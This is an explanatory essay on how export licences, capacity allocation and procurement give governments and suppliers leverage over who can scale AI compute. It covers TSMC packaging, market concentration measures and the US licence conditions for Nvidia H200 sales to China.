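# Access leverage in AI: how licences, capacity allocation and procurement decide who can scale

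## What scaling AI requires and who can grant or refuse it

Developers train large AI models by processing enormous amounts of data on thousands of specialised chips, and they need more chips to run the finished models for users. This processing capacity is usually called compute. A developer that wants a stronger model or more customers generally needs more compute, which means more chips, memory, buildings and electricity.

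In 2026 several of these inputs are scarce. Few firms supply them and new supply takes years to arrive, so a company with plenty of money can still fail to get them. Whoever controls such an input has access leverage, the power to influence others by deciding whether they get something they cannot soon replace, how much they get and on what terms. Governments have this leverage when they issue or refuse export licences, and manufacturers have it when they divide a year's output among customers who all want more. Grid operators, owners of cloud data centres and developers of leading AI models have it too.

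### What one data centre takes

Suppose a company outside the small circle of technology giants wants to build a large data centre for AI.

Scaling AI first requires chips. The most common type is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which does many simple calculations at the same time. Nvidia, the main seller, designs its chips and leaves the manufacturing to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. For advanced AI chips, the foundry is nearly always the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory in stacks beside it, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one working chip. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts TSMC's share of this packaging at roughly 90%.

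The company places one order, but any of several firms it never deals with can hold it up. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman, told analysts in July that packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Later that month, *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* (Chen, 2026) described chip designers who had orders but no supply to fill them. The company also has to wait behind larger buyers. According to Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works*, Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon order Nvidia's chips years ahead. Nvidia can therefore refuse the order or delay it, which may amount to refusal. TSMC and the memory makers can do the same indirectly, and the US government can stop the sale altogether if its export rules cover the company's country.

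The company next needs a site. Land is easy to find, but the company also needs permission to build on it and often to draw cooling water. Planning authorities can refuse, and courts can send a project back. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes the Cerrillos project in Santiago, Chile, where an environmental court required the assessment to take account of climate effects. Refusing a site is probably the weakest refusal on the list, since a company that one town turns away can try another.

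Electricity is harder to secure. The power industry classes a big AI data centre as a large load, meaning a single customer big enough, often at tens of megawatts or more, to need its own grid study and approval. The local utility or grid operator decides whether and when to connect it, under a regulator's rules. Some regulators, including Ireland's, now have a connection policy specifically for data centres. Other users want the same capacity, and Marciniak cites parts of London where a shortage of it has coincided with delays to new housing.

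The company could try to bypass the grid by generating its own power with gas turbines, but it would then have to wait for turbines from one of three large manufacturers, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy or Mitsubishi Power. Martucci (2026) reported in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* that GE Vernova's backlog had grown from 100 to 116 gigawatts in a single quarter. (A gigawatt is about the output of one large nuclear reactor.) Siemens Energy's backlog was close to 70 gigawatts in August, according to Penrod (2026) in *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*. All three manufacturers are expanding, and Patel (2026) reported in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* that a fourth, Ansaldo Energia, has returned to the American market.

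All of this costs money, which banks, bondholders and shareholders can withhold. But there are many of them, and a borrower rejected by one lender can usually find another at a worse rate, so finance works more like an ordinary market than chips or grid connections do. Its main effect is on access to the other requirements. Marciniak argues that the fixed costs of AI favour firms that can fund large projects themselves or reserve scarce capacity years in advance. A supplier can also be a lender. On the July call, an analyst pointed out that some of TSMC's direct customers, the chip companies, now finance and invest in the businesses that create demand for AI. Wei answered that TSMC does not.

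### Renting instead of building

A company that cannot get all this can rent computing over the internet from a hyperscale cloud, a business that runs very large data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own the biggest of these clouds. Even leading AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI depend on such arrangements. When they sign partnership deals, according to Axios, they are buying reserved GPU capacity, network bandwidth and storage, not real estate. Colocation falls between these options, as the customer brings its own hardware and rents only the space for it.

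A company that rents computing capacity doesn't need a building permit or a turbine, but it does depend on a cloud provider. The provider decides how much capacity each customer can actually get, and may want the same machines for itself. Marciniak stresses that one company may run the cloud, develop models and sell them inside its office software or search engine, in which case the customer is renting from a competitor. Customers can leave, but switching is costly once they have fitted their data, security and staff skills to one provider.

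The cheapest route is to use another firm's model through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends requests to the model, which runs on the provider's computers, so the customer needs no AI chips of its own. The customer must accept the provider's terms of service, which can define acceptable uses and let the provider suspend an account. Switching to a different model may help less than it appears to because, as Marciniak notes, several competing models can depend on the same cloud or chip supplier. A company can also download an open-weight model, which is a trained model that its developer has published. The developer can't then cut off the company's access, but the company needs compute to run the model.

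### How this differs from market power

A holder of access leverage chooses who gets a scarce good, how much they get and on what terms, so a buyer who offers the full price may still get nothing. An ordinary monopolist, by contrast, raises the price but serves anyone still willing to pay it. Allocating a scarce good by permission, quota, queue or priority, rather than to the highest bidder, is called non-price rationing.

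TSMC is a good example because Wei has talked fairly openly about prices. He said in July that he would like to charge four or five times as much, but that customers could not survive such a sudden increase. He joked that he envied the memory makers, some of whom, by his account, keep 86% of their revenue after production costs. TSMC kept 67.7% that quarter. When a firm charges too little to bring demand down to supply, it has to decide who gets the product by some means other than price. TSMC does this through planning. Wei described working with customers to allocate wafers, the silicon discs on which TSMC makes chips, among different kinds of processor. TSMC also checks how far its customers' customers have got with their data centres, including the buildings and racks, so that its chips do not end up in a warehouse. A developer with a half-finished building presumably does badly in such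 a check.

When orders exceed TSMC's supply of wafers, any rule for dividing them leaves some customers short, and TSMC applies the rule. Wei said in April that "we do not pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers" (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), which may be a fair account of his intentions. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) cited supply-chain sources as saying that TSMC was adjusting its allocation of advanced capacity. It also reported that Nvidia and Apple still had most of that capacity, while Amazon's cloud business had gained some for its own AI chips. In October, *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cited sources as saying that the company was becoming more explicit about the bargaining power its technology and scale give it.

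Price still matters. According to Chen's July article, older-technology foundries and packaging firms charged more as the shortage spread to them. Most firms with access leverage also have market power, and they can use both on the same customer.

"Access leverage" is a descriptive label, not an established theory. It rests mainly on four older ideas that Akimitsu reviews. Hirschman (1945) argued that lopsided trade dependence turns into political power, and Baldwin (1985) set out a framework for economic statecraft. Farrell and Newman (2019) described how states weaponise the central nodes of economic networks. In the economics of foreclosure, a firm uses its control of a bottleneck to shut out rivals (Rey and Tirole 2007).

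### Licence, allocation and procurement

Holders of access leverage use three main instruments, and governments and firms both use all of them.

A licence is a permission, usually with conditions, that the issuer can refuse or take back. An export licence, for example, is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a named recipient. The United States requires one for advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200 when the buyer is in China, and China has required one since 2023 for gallium, a metal that chipmakers need. An AI developer's terms of service are a similar, private form of permission. They allow some uses and forbid others, and the developer can withdraw the permission by closing an account.

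Allocation means dividing a limited supply among people who together want more than there is. TSMC allocates wafers and packaging, and cloud providers allocate GPUs. On the public side, grid operators allocate connections, and governments decide which researchers get time on publicly funded supercomputers.

In procurement, a large buyer attaches terms to winning or keeping its contracts, and a seller that depends on those contracts has to meet the terms or lose the business. A government department can do this to an AI developer, and a cloud company can do it to an equipment supplier. Procurement fits the definition of access leverage a little awkwardly, because the seller depends on a customer it cannot soon replace, rather than on a component. It is still close enough to the other mechanisms to treat with them, because one party decides who gets in and on what terms. Large buyers can also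 put pressure on public authorities. Marciniak observes that a few hyperscale customers may be big enough to affect the planning of a power system while remaining free to take their data centres to another jurisdiction.

### How slow is slow to substitute

A refusal is effective only while the refused party's outside option, the best it can do without access, is poor. That option might be a substitute, an older product or making the input itself. For several AI inputs, creating a new outside option takes years.

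| What someone has to build or buy | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | 2–3 years to build, then 1–2 years to raise output | TSMC, April 2026 |
| New generation of chip technology, from development to volume production | 5–7 years | TSMC, July 2026 |
| Transmission line | 4–8 years | Akimitsu, from the International Energy Agency |
| Grid connection for a new US power plant | about 5 years in the queue | Akimitsu, from a 2024 study |
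| Gas turbine, Siemens Energy | 3 years or more | Penrod, August 2026 |
| Gas turbine, GE Vernova | reservations now open for 2031 | Martucci, July 2026 |

The five-year queue is for power plants waiting to supply the grid, not for data centres waiting to draw from it, though a shortage of new plants eventually affects data centres too. The chip figures come from Wei, who had a strong incentive to tell investors that competitors have no shortcuts. Still, TSMC's construction plans roughly fit his figures. The company is adding three factories for its 3-nanometre process, one of its most advanced, and expects volume production in Taiwan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the second half, and in Japan in 2028.

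Switching to an existing rival foundry would also be slow. Chip designers have to fit their designs to one foundry's process, run test chips, and then wait while the foundry prepares capacity, which Wei says takes about five years in all. Packaging constraints may ease sooner. Analysts on both calls asked about Intel's competing packaging method, and Wei said he welcomed it because it would relieve some of the demand on TSMC.

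More spending has not closed the gap between supply and demand so far. In July, TSMC raised its 2026 investment budget from between $52 billion and $56 billion to between $60 billion and $64 billion. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that Wei said in October that customers kept raising their requests, that the gap was still large, and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow. He also said that TSMC was in talks with TeraFab, the project Tesla and SpaceX have started to make their own chips. The cooperation could take several forms, he said, but TSMC would have to run the factory.

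## When control of an input becomes control over access

Banks in most countries arrange international transfers through SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries messages between them. The United States and its allies can get information about payments from SWIFT and have it cut off a country's banks. Many internet hubs are under American jurisdiction, and the US government can make the companies that run them hand over information, but it lacks the domestic institutions to make them cut off other countries. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) uses this contrast to argue that a state can exploit a hub only if it has legal authority over the hub and institutions that can use that authority.

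Control of a scarce AI input becomes access leverage when supply is concentrated, substitutes are slow to arrive, and the holder can exclude particular buyers and see who ends up using the input. Buyers also have to believe that the holder would refuse them, even though refusing usually means losing a sale.

### How concentrated each layer is

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage market share. A market with one supplier scores 100² = 10,000, and a market with four equal suppliers scores 4 × 25² = 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score. American antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800. Until 2023, the threshold was 2,500.

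Akimitsu puts the layers of the AI supply chain on this scale, with values as of July 2026. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, in the last row, print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
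| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

These figures vary in reliability. The model figure comes from OpenRouter, a platform that passes users' requests to many different models, so it covers only that platform's customers on one day in July. The cloud figure uses revenue as a proxy for installed computing capacity. The memory and packaging figures come from market-research firms and change from quarter to quarter. Akimitsu also leaves small unnamed suppliers out of the sum of squares, which makes each index a lower bound. The packaging index, for instance, is TSMC's 90% share squared. Still,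 the gap between cloud and memory is wide enough that moderate errors would not change the order.

The index also depends on whether shares are counted by company or by country. The gallium figure treats China as one supplier, although several companies may produce the metal there. Those companies act as a single supplier only when the government decides for all of them, as it did when it put gallium exports under licence. For new leading AI models, the index was around 490 in 2025 when counted by developer, which is very low. It was about 5,539 in 2026 when counted by the developer's country, though that year's count covers only 23 models through July. No single developer can keep a customer from getting good models, but a government with authority over all its country's developers might come much closer to doing so.

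The index started out as a measure of this kind of national power. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, trace it to a book that the economist Albert Hirschman wrote in 1941–42, with Germany's economic pressure on its neighbours in mind. Hirschman argued that lopsided trade gives the larger country power. If a small country sends half its exports to a large neighbour that gets only 2% of its imports from the small country, stopping the trade would hurt the small country far more, so the large one can make demands. A large country can also create this dependence on purpose by steering its trade towards small partners. Hirschman disagreed with Adam Smith, who had thought that free trade would prevent this by spreading trade across so many small channels that no single interruption would matter much. He built the index to measure how far a country's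 trade was concentrated in a few big channels. Economists later adopted it to study firms and mostly forgot its original purpose.

### Concentration without power, and power without concentration

A high HHI doesn't prove that any firm has power. Shapiro (2019), whom Akimitsu cites, warns that a market can become concentrated because efficient firms won customers. A large share also gives a firm little power if new firms can enter easily or if its buyers are powerful. TSMC's power is partly limited by its buyers, since it could hardly turn away Nvidia or Apple without wrecking its own business. A small chip designer has no such protection.

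Akimitsu replies that the usual criticism applies to badly drawn markets. If the market is "semiconductors", a high share may mean little, because buyers can switch to something else in the same category. Akimitsu instead measures single production steps that a chipmaker cannot skip or replace, so the index is high exactly where chipmakers have no alternative.

This seems right for EUV machines. It is less convincing for packaging, where Intel already offers a competing method, and it leaves open how long the boundary will stay where it is. A step that nobody can replace this year may have three substitutes in five years, and the index would show this only after buyers had started to switch.

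A supplier can also have power in a market that isn't concentrated. Akimitsu gives no HHI for electricity because the obstacle there is a queue, not a supplier's market share. A developer with a half-built data centre depends on one local grid operator, however many operators the country has. The cloud market as a whole is about as competitive as one with seven equal suppliers, but switching costs can still tie a customer to one of them. The index is a decent way to find possible leverage, but whether that leverage is real depends on what a particular buyer could do after being refused.

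### Why refusal can hurt more than a price rise

A supplier with few competitors could simply charge more. For many inputs, though, this would barely bother the buyer.

Let C be the cost of making one unit of a product, p the price of an input and x the amount of that input in each unit. The input's share of cost is then

θ = px / C

If the price rises by a small amount dp, the producer pays x · dp more for what it already uses. It could also change its mix of inputs, but it was already using the cheapest mix, so a small change in the mix saves almost nothing. Therefore dC/dp = x. The elasticity of cost with respect to the input's price, meaning the percentage change in cost for a 1% change in price, is

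(dC/dp) × (p/C) = px / C = θ

The elasticity of a product's cost with respect to an input's price equals the input's share of that cost. If an input makes up 0.1% of the cost, a 1% rise in its price raises the product's cost by 0.001%.

Suppose a chip costs $100 to make and contains ten cents' worth of some metal. If the metal becomes ten times as expensive, the chip costs $100.90, an increase of 0.9%, or less if the producer finds a way to use less of the metal. But if the producer can't get the metal and has no substitute, it can't make any chips. Akimitsu concludes that when the supply of a mineral is concentrated, the danger to chipmakers is losing access to it, and that its price hardly matters to them.

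Natural disasters provide some evidence for this. Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), whom Akimitsu also cites, found that when disasters hit suppliers, their customers suffered large losses, concentrated in cases where the input was specific and hard to substitute.

"Nothing else will do" is carrying much of the argument. Clayton and colleagues make this precise for a country that buys many inputs and faces a cut-off of some of them. When inputs can replace one another to some degree, the loss is

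β / (σ − 1) × ln(1 / (1 − Ω))

where Ω is the share of the country's spending that goes on the inputs it would lose, σ measures how easily inputs replace one another, and β (between 0 and 1) measures returns to scale. The result is in logarithms, so for small values it is roughly the fraction of output lost. Take β = 0.8 and an input with 0.1% of spending. If substitution is easy (σ = 5), losing the input costs about 0.02% of output. If it's hard (σ = 1.1), the loss is about 0.8%. As σ falls towards 1 the loss grows without limit, and at 1 or below, losing any single input stops production entirely. A small cost share therefore makes an input dangerous only in combination with very poor substitutes. With good substitutes, a cheap input is just cheap.

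Producers can often use less of a material without giving it up entirely. Rare-earth use per unit is nearly 30% below its 2010 level, according to Akimitsu, and the US Department of Energy estimates that a doubling in price would cut the heavy rare-earth content of certain magnets by about 43%. A partial restriction therefore usually does less damage per tonne withheld than a complete one.

The argument also doesn't apply to every layer. Akimitsu cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that servers make up 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre. By the same formula, if servers doubled in price and the owner bought as many as before, the total would rise by 60%. Nvidia can therefore hurt a buyer of finished AI chips quite badly through price alone, and it can also refuse to sell. A gallium supplier has nearly no leverage except refusal.

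### The most a buyer will concede

How much can the holder of an input demand? Clayton and colleagues define power as the ability to get someone to do something they otherwise wouldn't want to do, and the limit follows almost directly. The target compares two situations. In one it meets the demand and keeps its access, and in the other it refuses and takes its outside option. If complying leaves it worse off, it refuses. So

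largest possible concession = value of access − value of the outside option

Suppose access to a chip is worth 100 to a buyer after it has paid the usual price. A substitute would be worth 70, and switching would cost 10, so the buyer's outside option is worth 60. The supplier can therefore make further demands that cost the buyer up to 40. If they cost more than that, the buyer will switch.

A few years later the substitute is better and worth 95, and the buyer has already paid to switch its software and train its staff. The supplier can now get at most 5. It may still be the largest producer, with the same market share and a similar HHI, but it has lost most of its leverage over this buyer.

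Price and access leverage draw on the same 40. A supplier that has already raised its price by 35 has only 5 left for other conditions. If it has taken all 40 through price, the buyer has no reason to accept further conditions, because it would lose nothing by leaving. TSMC, by contrast, charges less for its wafers than customers would pay during the shortage, so they have a lot to lose by damaging the relationship.

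The holder can increase its leverage by making the buyer's outside option worse, e.g. by persuading other suppliers to refuse too, or by adding something the buyer wants to the access it offers. Economists call the second approach a positive threat if the holder will withdraw the benefit when the buyer doesn't comply. Clayton and colleagues expect that a buyer that fears a cut-off has reason to develop its own supply in advance, which erodes the leverage before anyone has used it. They expect a promised benefit to give the buyer less reason to prepare, because it doesn't make the outside option worse.

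Large buyers face the same kind of limit when they threaten to take their business away, because the seller compares what the contract is worth with what it could earn elsewhere. Sanctions on Russian oil and gas after the invasion of Ukraine were less effective than they could have been because Russia could still sell to China and India.

The 40 is a maximum, and actual concessions may be much smaller. Kranz (2026), in *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security*, models a country that threatens a trade crisis to extract concessions from another. The size of those concessions depends on how politically painful shortages would be on each side, how reliable third countries are as suppliers, how much the two countries depend on each other's trade, and norms against yielding to coercion. A government might accept greater losses from resisting than from complying because it expects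 voters to punish it for giving in or other countries to try the same thing.

Gurney, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence*, think Farrell and Newman's account leaves out this sort of internal politics. In their model, outside pressure can work through a country's firms and citizens for a while without much opposition. Once the government detects the pressure and identifies its source, it starts to push back and becomes better able to resist. This is plausible, but the support so far comes from a simulation of 972 abstract designs rather than from historical cases. If the model is right, it suggests that a quiet delay works better than a loud public refusal, at least when the target is a government.

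### Shutting buyers out, and knowing who they are

Farrell and Newman distinguish two advantages that a state can get from controlling a hub. The *chokepoint effect* is the ability to limit or penalise others' use of the hub. The *panopticon effect* is the ability to learn what others are doing from the information that passes through it. SWIFT gives the United States and its allies both advantages, so long as they agree with one another. Internet hubs give the United States only the panopticon effect.

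These hubs are hard to avoid for commercial reasons. Banks join the messaging system that other banks already use, and a rival system has to persuade many of them to switch at the same time. Businesses created the hubs to save money, and states began using them for their own purposes later. Farrell and Newman distinguish the power this gives states from ordinary bilateral dependence, where one country relies on another's goods, and from the power of a country with a big domestic market. A state with authority over a hub can also put pressure on third parties. For example, the United States has pressed European banks to stop financing trade with Iran.

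It's not obvious how well Farrell and Newman's theory fits AI chips. They exclude ordinary commodity markets with many suppliers and no need for network infrastructure. Chips have few suppliers, but they don't pass continuously through a hub as payments do. A bank's messages stop when SWIFT disconnects it, but a customer refused by a chipmaker keeps the chips it already has, so leverage over chips is mostly leverage over growth and replacement. Renting compute is closer to the SWIFT case, because the cloud provider can switch off a service the customer is using.

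A company or state that controls an input but can't see where it goes will have trouble refusing the right people, since a forbidden buyer can go through a permitted one. The panopticon effect therefore supports the chokepoint effect. TSMC's checks on its customers' customers are a private-sector example, since they also show the company who is about to scale up.

### Making the threat believable

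A supplier that refuses a customer loses the sale and may have to sell the goods to someone else for less. The customer knows this and may ignore a threat to cut it off. Clayton and colleagues point out that this problem is worst when the threat is made only once. A country that repeatedly threatens many targets may find it worth taking a loss now to protect its reputation, since backing down would lead others to expect it to do so again. In a shortage, the problem mostly goes away for suppliers because refusing one customer costs almost nothing when another is waiting for the same chips.

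Threats to withhold inputs can also be stronger in combination. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) studies a powerful country, or hegemon, that can coordinate many suppliers. Suppose two suppliers sell inputs that can largely replace each other. A buyer's future business is worth 100 if it can use both, 85 if it can use only one, and nothing if it can use neither. Either supplier can reduce that value by only 15 if it withholds its input alone, but together they can reduce it to nothing.

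In the model, a joint threat from suppliers can benefit the buyer. Contracts between countries are hard to enforce, so a buyer could take delivery and not pay. A supplier acting alone will only accept an order too small to be worth cheating over, which here means about 15 (if we ignore discounting and assume that the supplier could recover nothing). Two suppliers acting separately would accept about 30 in total, but they can safely accept up to 100 if both promise to cut the buyer off for cheating either one. The hegemon arranges this and demands something in return, such as money, a change of policy or a promise to stop buying from a rival. The buyer agrees because it still comes out ahead. Clayton and colleagues prove that the hegemon can never do worse by combining every threat it can.

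The paper gives the example of a threat to block semiconductors and also suspend access to the dollar-based financial system. A firm that could do without American chips might still give in if it would lose access to that financial system too. In this framework, an input is strategic when many targets use it, it adds a lot of value for them and its substitutes are poor. However, the main model has only one hegemon and assumes that everyone has full information. With two hegemons, a target may be able to switch from one to the other, which improves its outside option.

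Private suppliers sometimes have a simpler reason to refuse: they compete with the customer. Akimitsu takes this idea of foreclosure from Rey and Tirole (2007). Suppose a cloud provider also sells AI models, and a rival developer wants to rent its machines. The rival expects to make a profit of 12 with them, but the added competition would lower prices and lose the provider 15 on its own models. The rival would pay at most 12, so no price works for both. The provider doesn't need a reputation for toughness to justify refusing, because refusing is already more profitable.

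### When a quantity limit beats a price

A government that wants less of something to reach a certain group of buyers could tax the sales or limit them directly. Weitzman (1974) gave the standard analysis of this choice. If the government knew everyone's costs, it could set a tax that produced the same quantity as any limit. But it usually doesn't know them, so its mistakes show up in the quantity sold if it sets a tax, and in the cost of complying if it sets a limit. A limit is better when the harm from one more unit rises steeply while the cost of giving up one more unit changes slowly, and a tax is better when the reverse is true.

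Suppose a government believes that a rival's army could do something dangerous with more than 100,000 advanced chips, but much less with fewer. It considers a tax, but it doesn't know how badly the rival wants the chips. Sales might fall to 60,000, or they might stay at 180,000. A quota of 100,000 rules out the second outcome. It may also block some commercially valuable sales, but the government accepts this because allowing too many sales would be worse. If each additional chip did about the same amount of harm, a tax would make more sense. So the case for a quota depends on the claim that there is a threshold, and people who favour quotas should have to defend that claim.

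Kranz argues that limiting quantities directly takes less information than using tariffs and subsidies. In a simple version of the proposed certificate scheme, an importer needs one certificate for each unit it brings in, each exported unit creates one, and the government auctions a fixed number more. Imports then can't exceed exports plus the auctioned number, regardless of production costs or a trading partner's subsidies. Negotiators who wanted the same result from tariffs and subsidies would have to know the costs and keep adjusting the rates. Kranz is writing about countries that want to protect their own supply, but a seller's quota has the same advantage. In both cases, the guarantee holds only if officials measure imports and exports correctly, so a chip quota doesn't limit chips that cross a border uncounted.

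The choice between a tax and a quota also decides who gets the money. The government collects a tax, but under a quota, if the seller doesn't change its price, whoever gets an allocation keeps the difference between that price and what the chip is worth to them. This gives buyers a strong reason to please the people who hand out allocations.

### Why compute is easier to withhold than data or models

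AI developers also need data and algorithms, but these are much harder to withhold than compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names four properties that set compute apart.

Large-scale compute is detectable, because training or running a leading model often takes thousands of specialised chips in a big data centre that draws a lot of power. It is excludable, because chips are physical objects that a supplier can decline to hand over. People can also measure, report and verify how much of it someone has. A few actors dominate several of the main steps in its supply chain, and supply responds slowly to demand. Data, algorithms and trained models, by contrast, are intangible and easy to copy, and one person can use them without leaving less for anyone else.

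These properties meet most of the conditions for leverage fairly well. Detectability and quantifiability let a supplier or government see who is scaling up and by how much, and enforce a quantity limit. But they don't make a threat credible or determine what a refused buyer could do instead. The paper warns about diversion and evasion, about better algorithms and hardware that reduce what a given amount of control achieves, and about specialised models that are dangerous but need little compute. It was written to assess compute as a tool for regulating AI, and its authors disagree about which uses of it would be desirable.

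A cluster of thousands of chips is much harder to hide than a few dozen in an office, and Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from compute controls altogether. Withholding chips also does little to stop people from using an existing open-weight model, because running a model takes far less compute than training it.

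## Export licences for AI chips sold to China

Nvidia's H200 is a processor for training and running AI models. Nvidia sells newer ones, but Chinese chipmakers had still not matched the H200 by November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The US government barred sales of the H200 to China until January 2026, then began approving them under many conditions. By the end of May it had approved nearly 900,000 chips of this class, but only a small share seem to have reached mainland data centres before Nvidia stopped shipping in November.

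### From presumption of denial to case-by-case review

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues export licences. In 2022 the Biden administration began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China because it feared the chips would strengthen China's military and erode the American lead in AI. BIS reviewed applications under a presumption of denial, meaning it refused them unless there was an exceptional reason to approve them. Nvidia and AMD, its main American competitor, redesigned some chips to stay within the limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted one of these, Nvidia's H20. S&P Global reported that by July the administration had assured Nvidia it would grant licences. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much more powerful H200.

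BIS put this into effect on 15 January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), applications for the H200 and similar chips get case-by-case review, in which officials judge each one on its own facts. An applicant that doesn't certify all the conditions falls back under the presumption of denial. The change covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. If Nvidia wanted to send the same chips straight from Taiwan, or to a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country, it would still face a presumption of denial. (BIS tightened the rules for third countries in November, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).)

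### Which chips qualify

A chip has to be under two limits. Its total processing performance (TPP) must be below 21,000, and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory, must be below 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The formula for TPP is

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. Chipmakers already count a multiply-accumulate as two operations when they publish a chip's speed, so in practice TPP is the published speed times the bit length.

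By Nvidia's published specifications, the H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. On 16-bit numbers it runs half as fast, which gives the same TPP. When formats give different results, the highest one counts, so a seller can't get a chip under the limit by quoting a slower format. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high, which assume the chip can skip half the multiplications because they involve zeros. The export rules ignore this shortcut. If they counted it, the H200 would have a TPP of about 31,700 and exceed the limit.

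The table compares the H200 with AMD's MI325X and with the B200, from Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell.

| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Under both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

AMD's chip is within the performance limit by 80 points, or 0.4%. BIS names it and the H200 as examples of what the rule covers, so the agency probably set the limit to fit existing products rather than at the level of performance where danger begins. Weitzman's argument for quantity limits depends on a danger threshold, and BIS doesn't give one.

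### What the seller has to certify

Suppose Nvidia wants to sell 50,000 H200s to a Chinese cloud company. It must apply to BIS and certify, among other things, that the sale won't delay any US customer's order for use in the United States. This covers US orders for any of Nvidia's advanced chips, including the newest. BIS lets applicants take account of normal lead times, so if a year is normal, a customer who waits a year has not suffered a delay. A stricter reading would block almost every sale during a shortage, because some American buyer is always waiting.

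Nvidia must also certify that the order won't use foundry capacity that would otherwise make equally advanced or better chips for American users. BIS reserves the right to check certifications by any method it considers appropriate, but this one depends on what TSMC would have produced instead, and it's hard to see how an official could check that except by asking Nvidia and TSMC. The condition also has little effect on chips that already exist, since their wafers have been used.

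Several conditions concern the buyer. Military, intelligence and weapons users must not receive the chips or get remote access to them. The Chinese company must have know-your-customer (KYC) procedures for establishing who its customers are and who ultimately controls them, and Nvidia must describe these procedures and the site's physical security to BIS. If the buyer plans to rent the chips out over the internet, Nvidia must list the intended remote users who are located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters there. This list would presumably include most of a Chinese cloud company's customers.

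A cloud company must also promise not to share the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of models trained on the chips with any user the licence doesn't name, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop the company from publishing an open-weight model trained on licensed H200s. So BIS is using access to a chip to set terms for what people make with it. Those terms would be hard to enforce, because officials in Washington would have to learn which machines in China had trained which model.

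The last condition is independent testing. Before export, a laboratory with its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the deal must confirm the performance figures in the application. The laboratory chooses a sample from each shipment and must test it on US territory. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips fly to the United States for testing before they go to China.

BIS and other agencies then decide. Nvidia said that review and licensing took more than half a year, and that its approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. How carefully officials reviewed the applications is in dispute. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved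 Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reported that every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as low. The *New York Times* found that two firms named in Nvidia's applications, Maginfra and New Matrix, had empty offices. Forkast lists Maginfra among the firms the government had cleared for H200s by July.

The AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill that a House committee passed by 42 votes to 2 in January, would give Congress 30 days to block a licence. The Senate Armed Services Committee has added the measure to its version of the annual defence bill.

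### Half of what Americans bought

Only one of the conditions limits how many chips China can have. Exports of a chip model to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what the seller has shipped to US customers for use in the United States. The US total covers shipments from the day the model first shipped to US customers until the day of the application. BIS describes the limit in units in its introduction to the rule, but the binding text uses total processing performance (TPP). The two measures give the same result as long as every unit has the same performance.

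If Nvidia has shipped one million H200s in the United States, it can send China 500,000 in total. If it has already sent 300,000, it can send 200,000 more.

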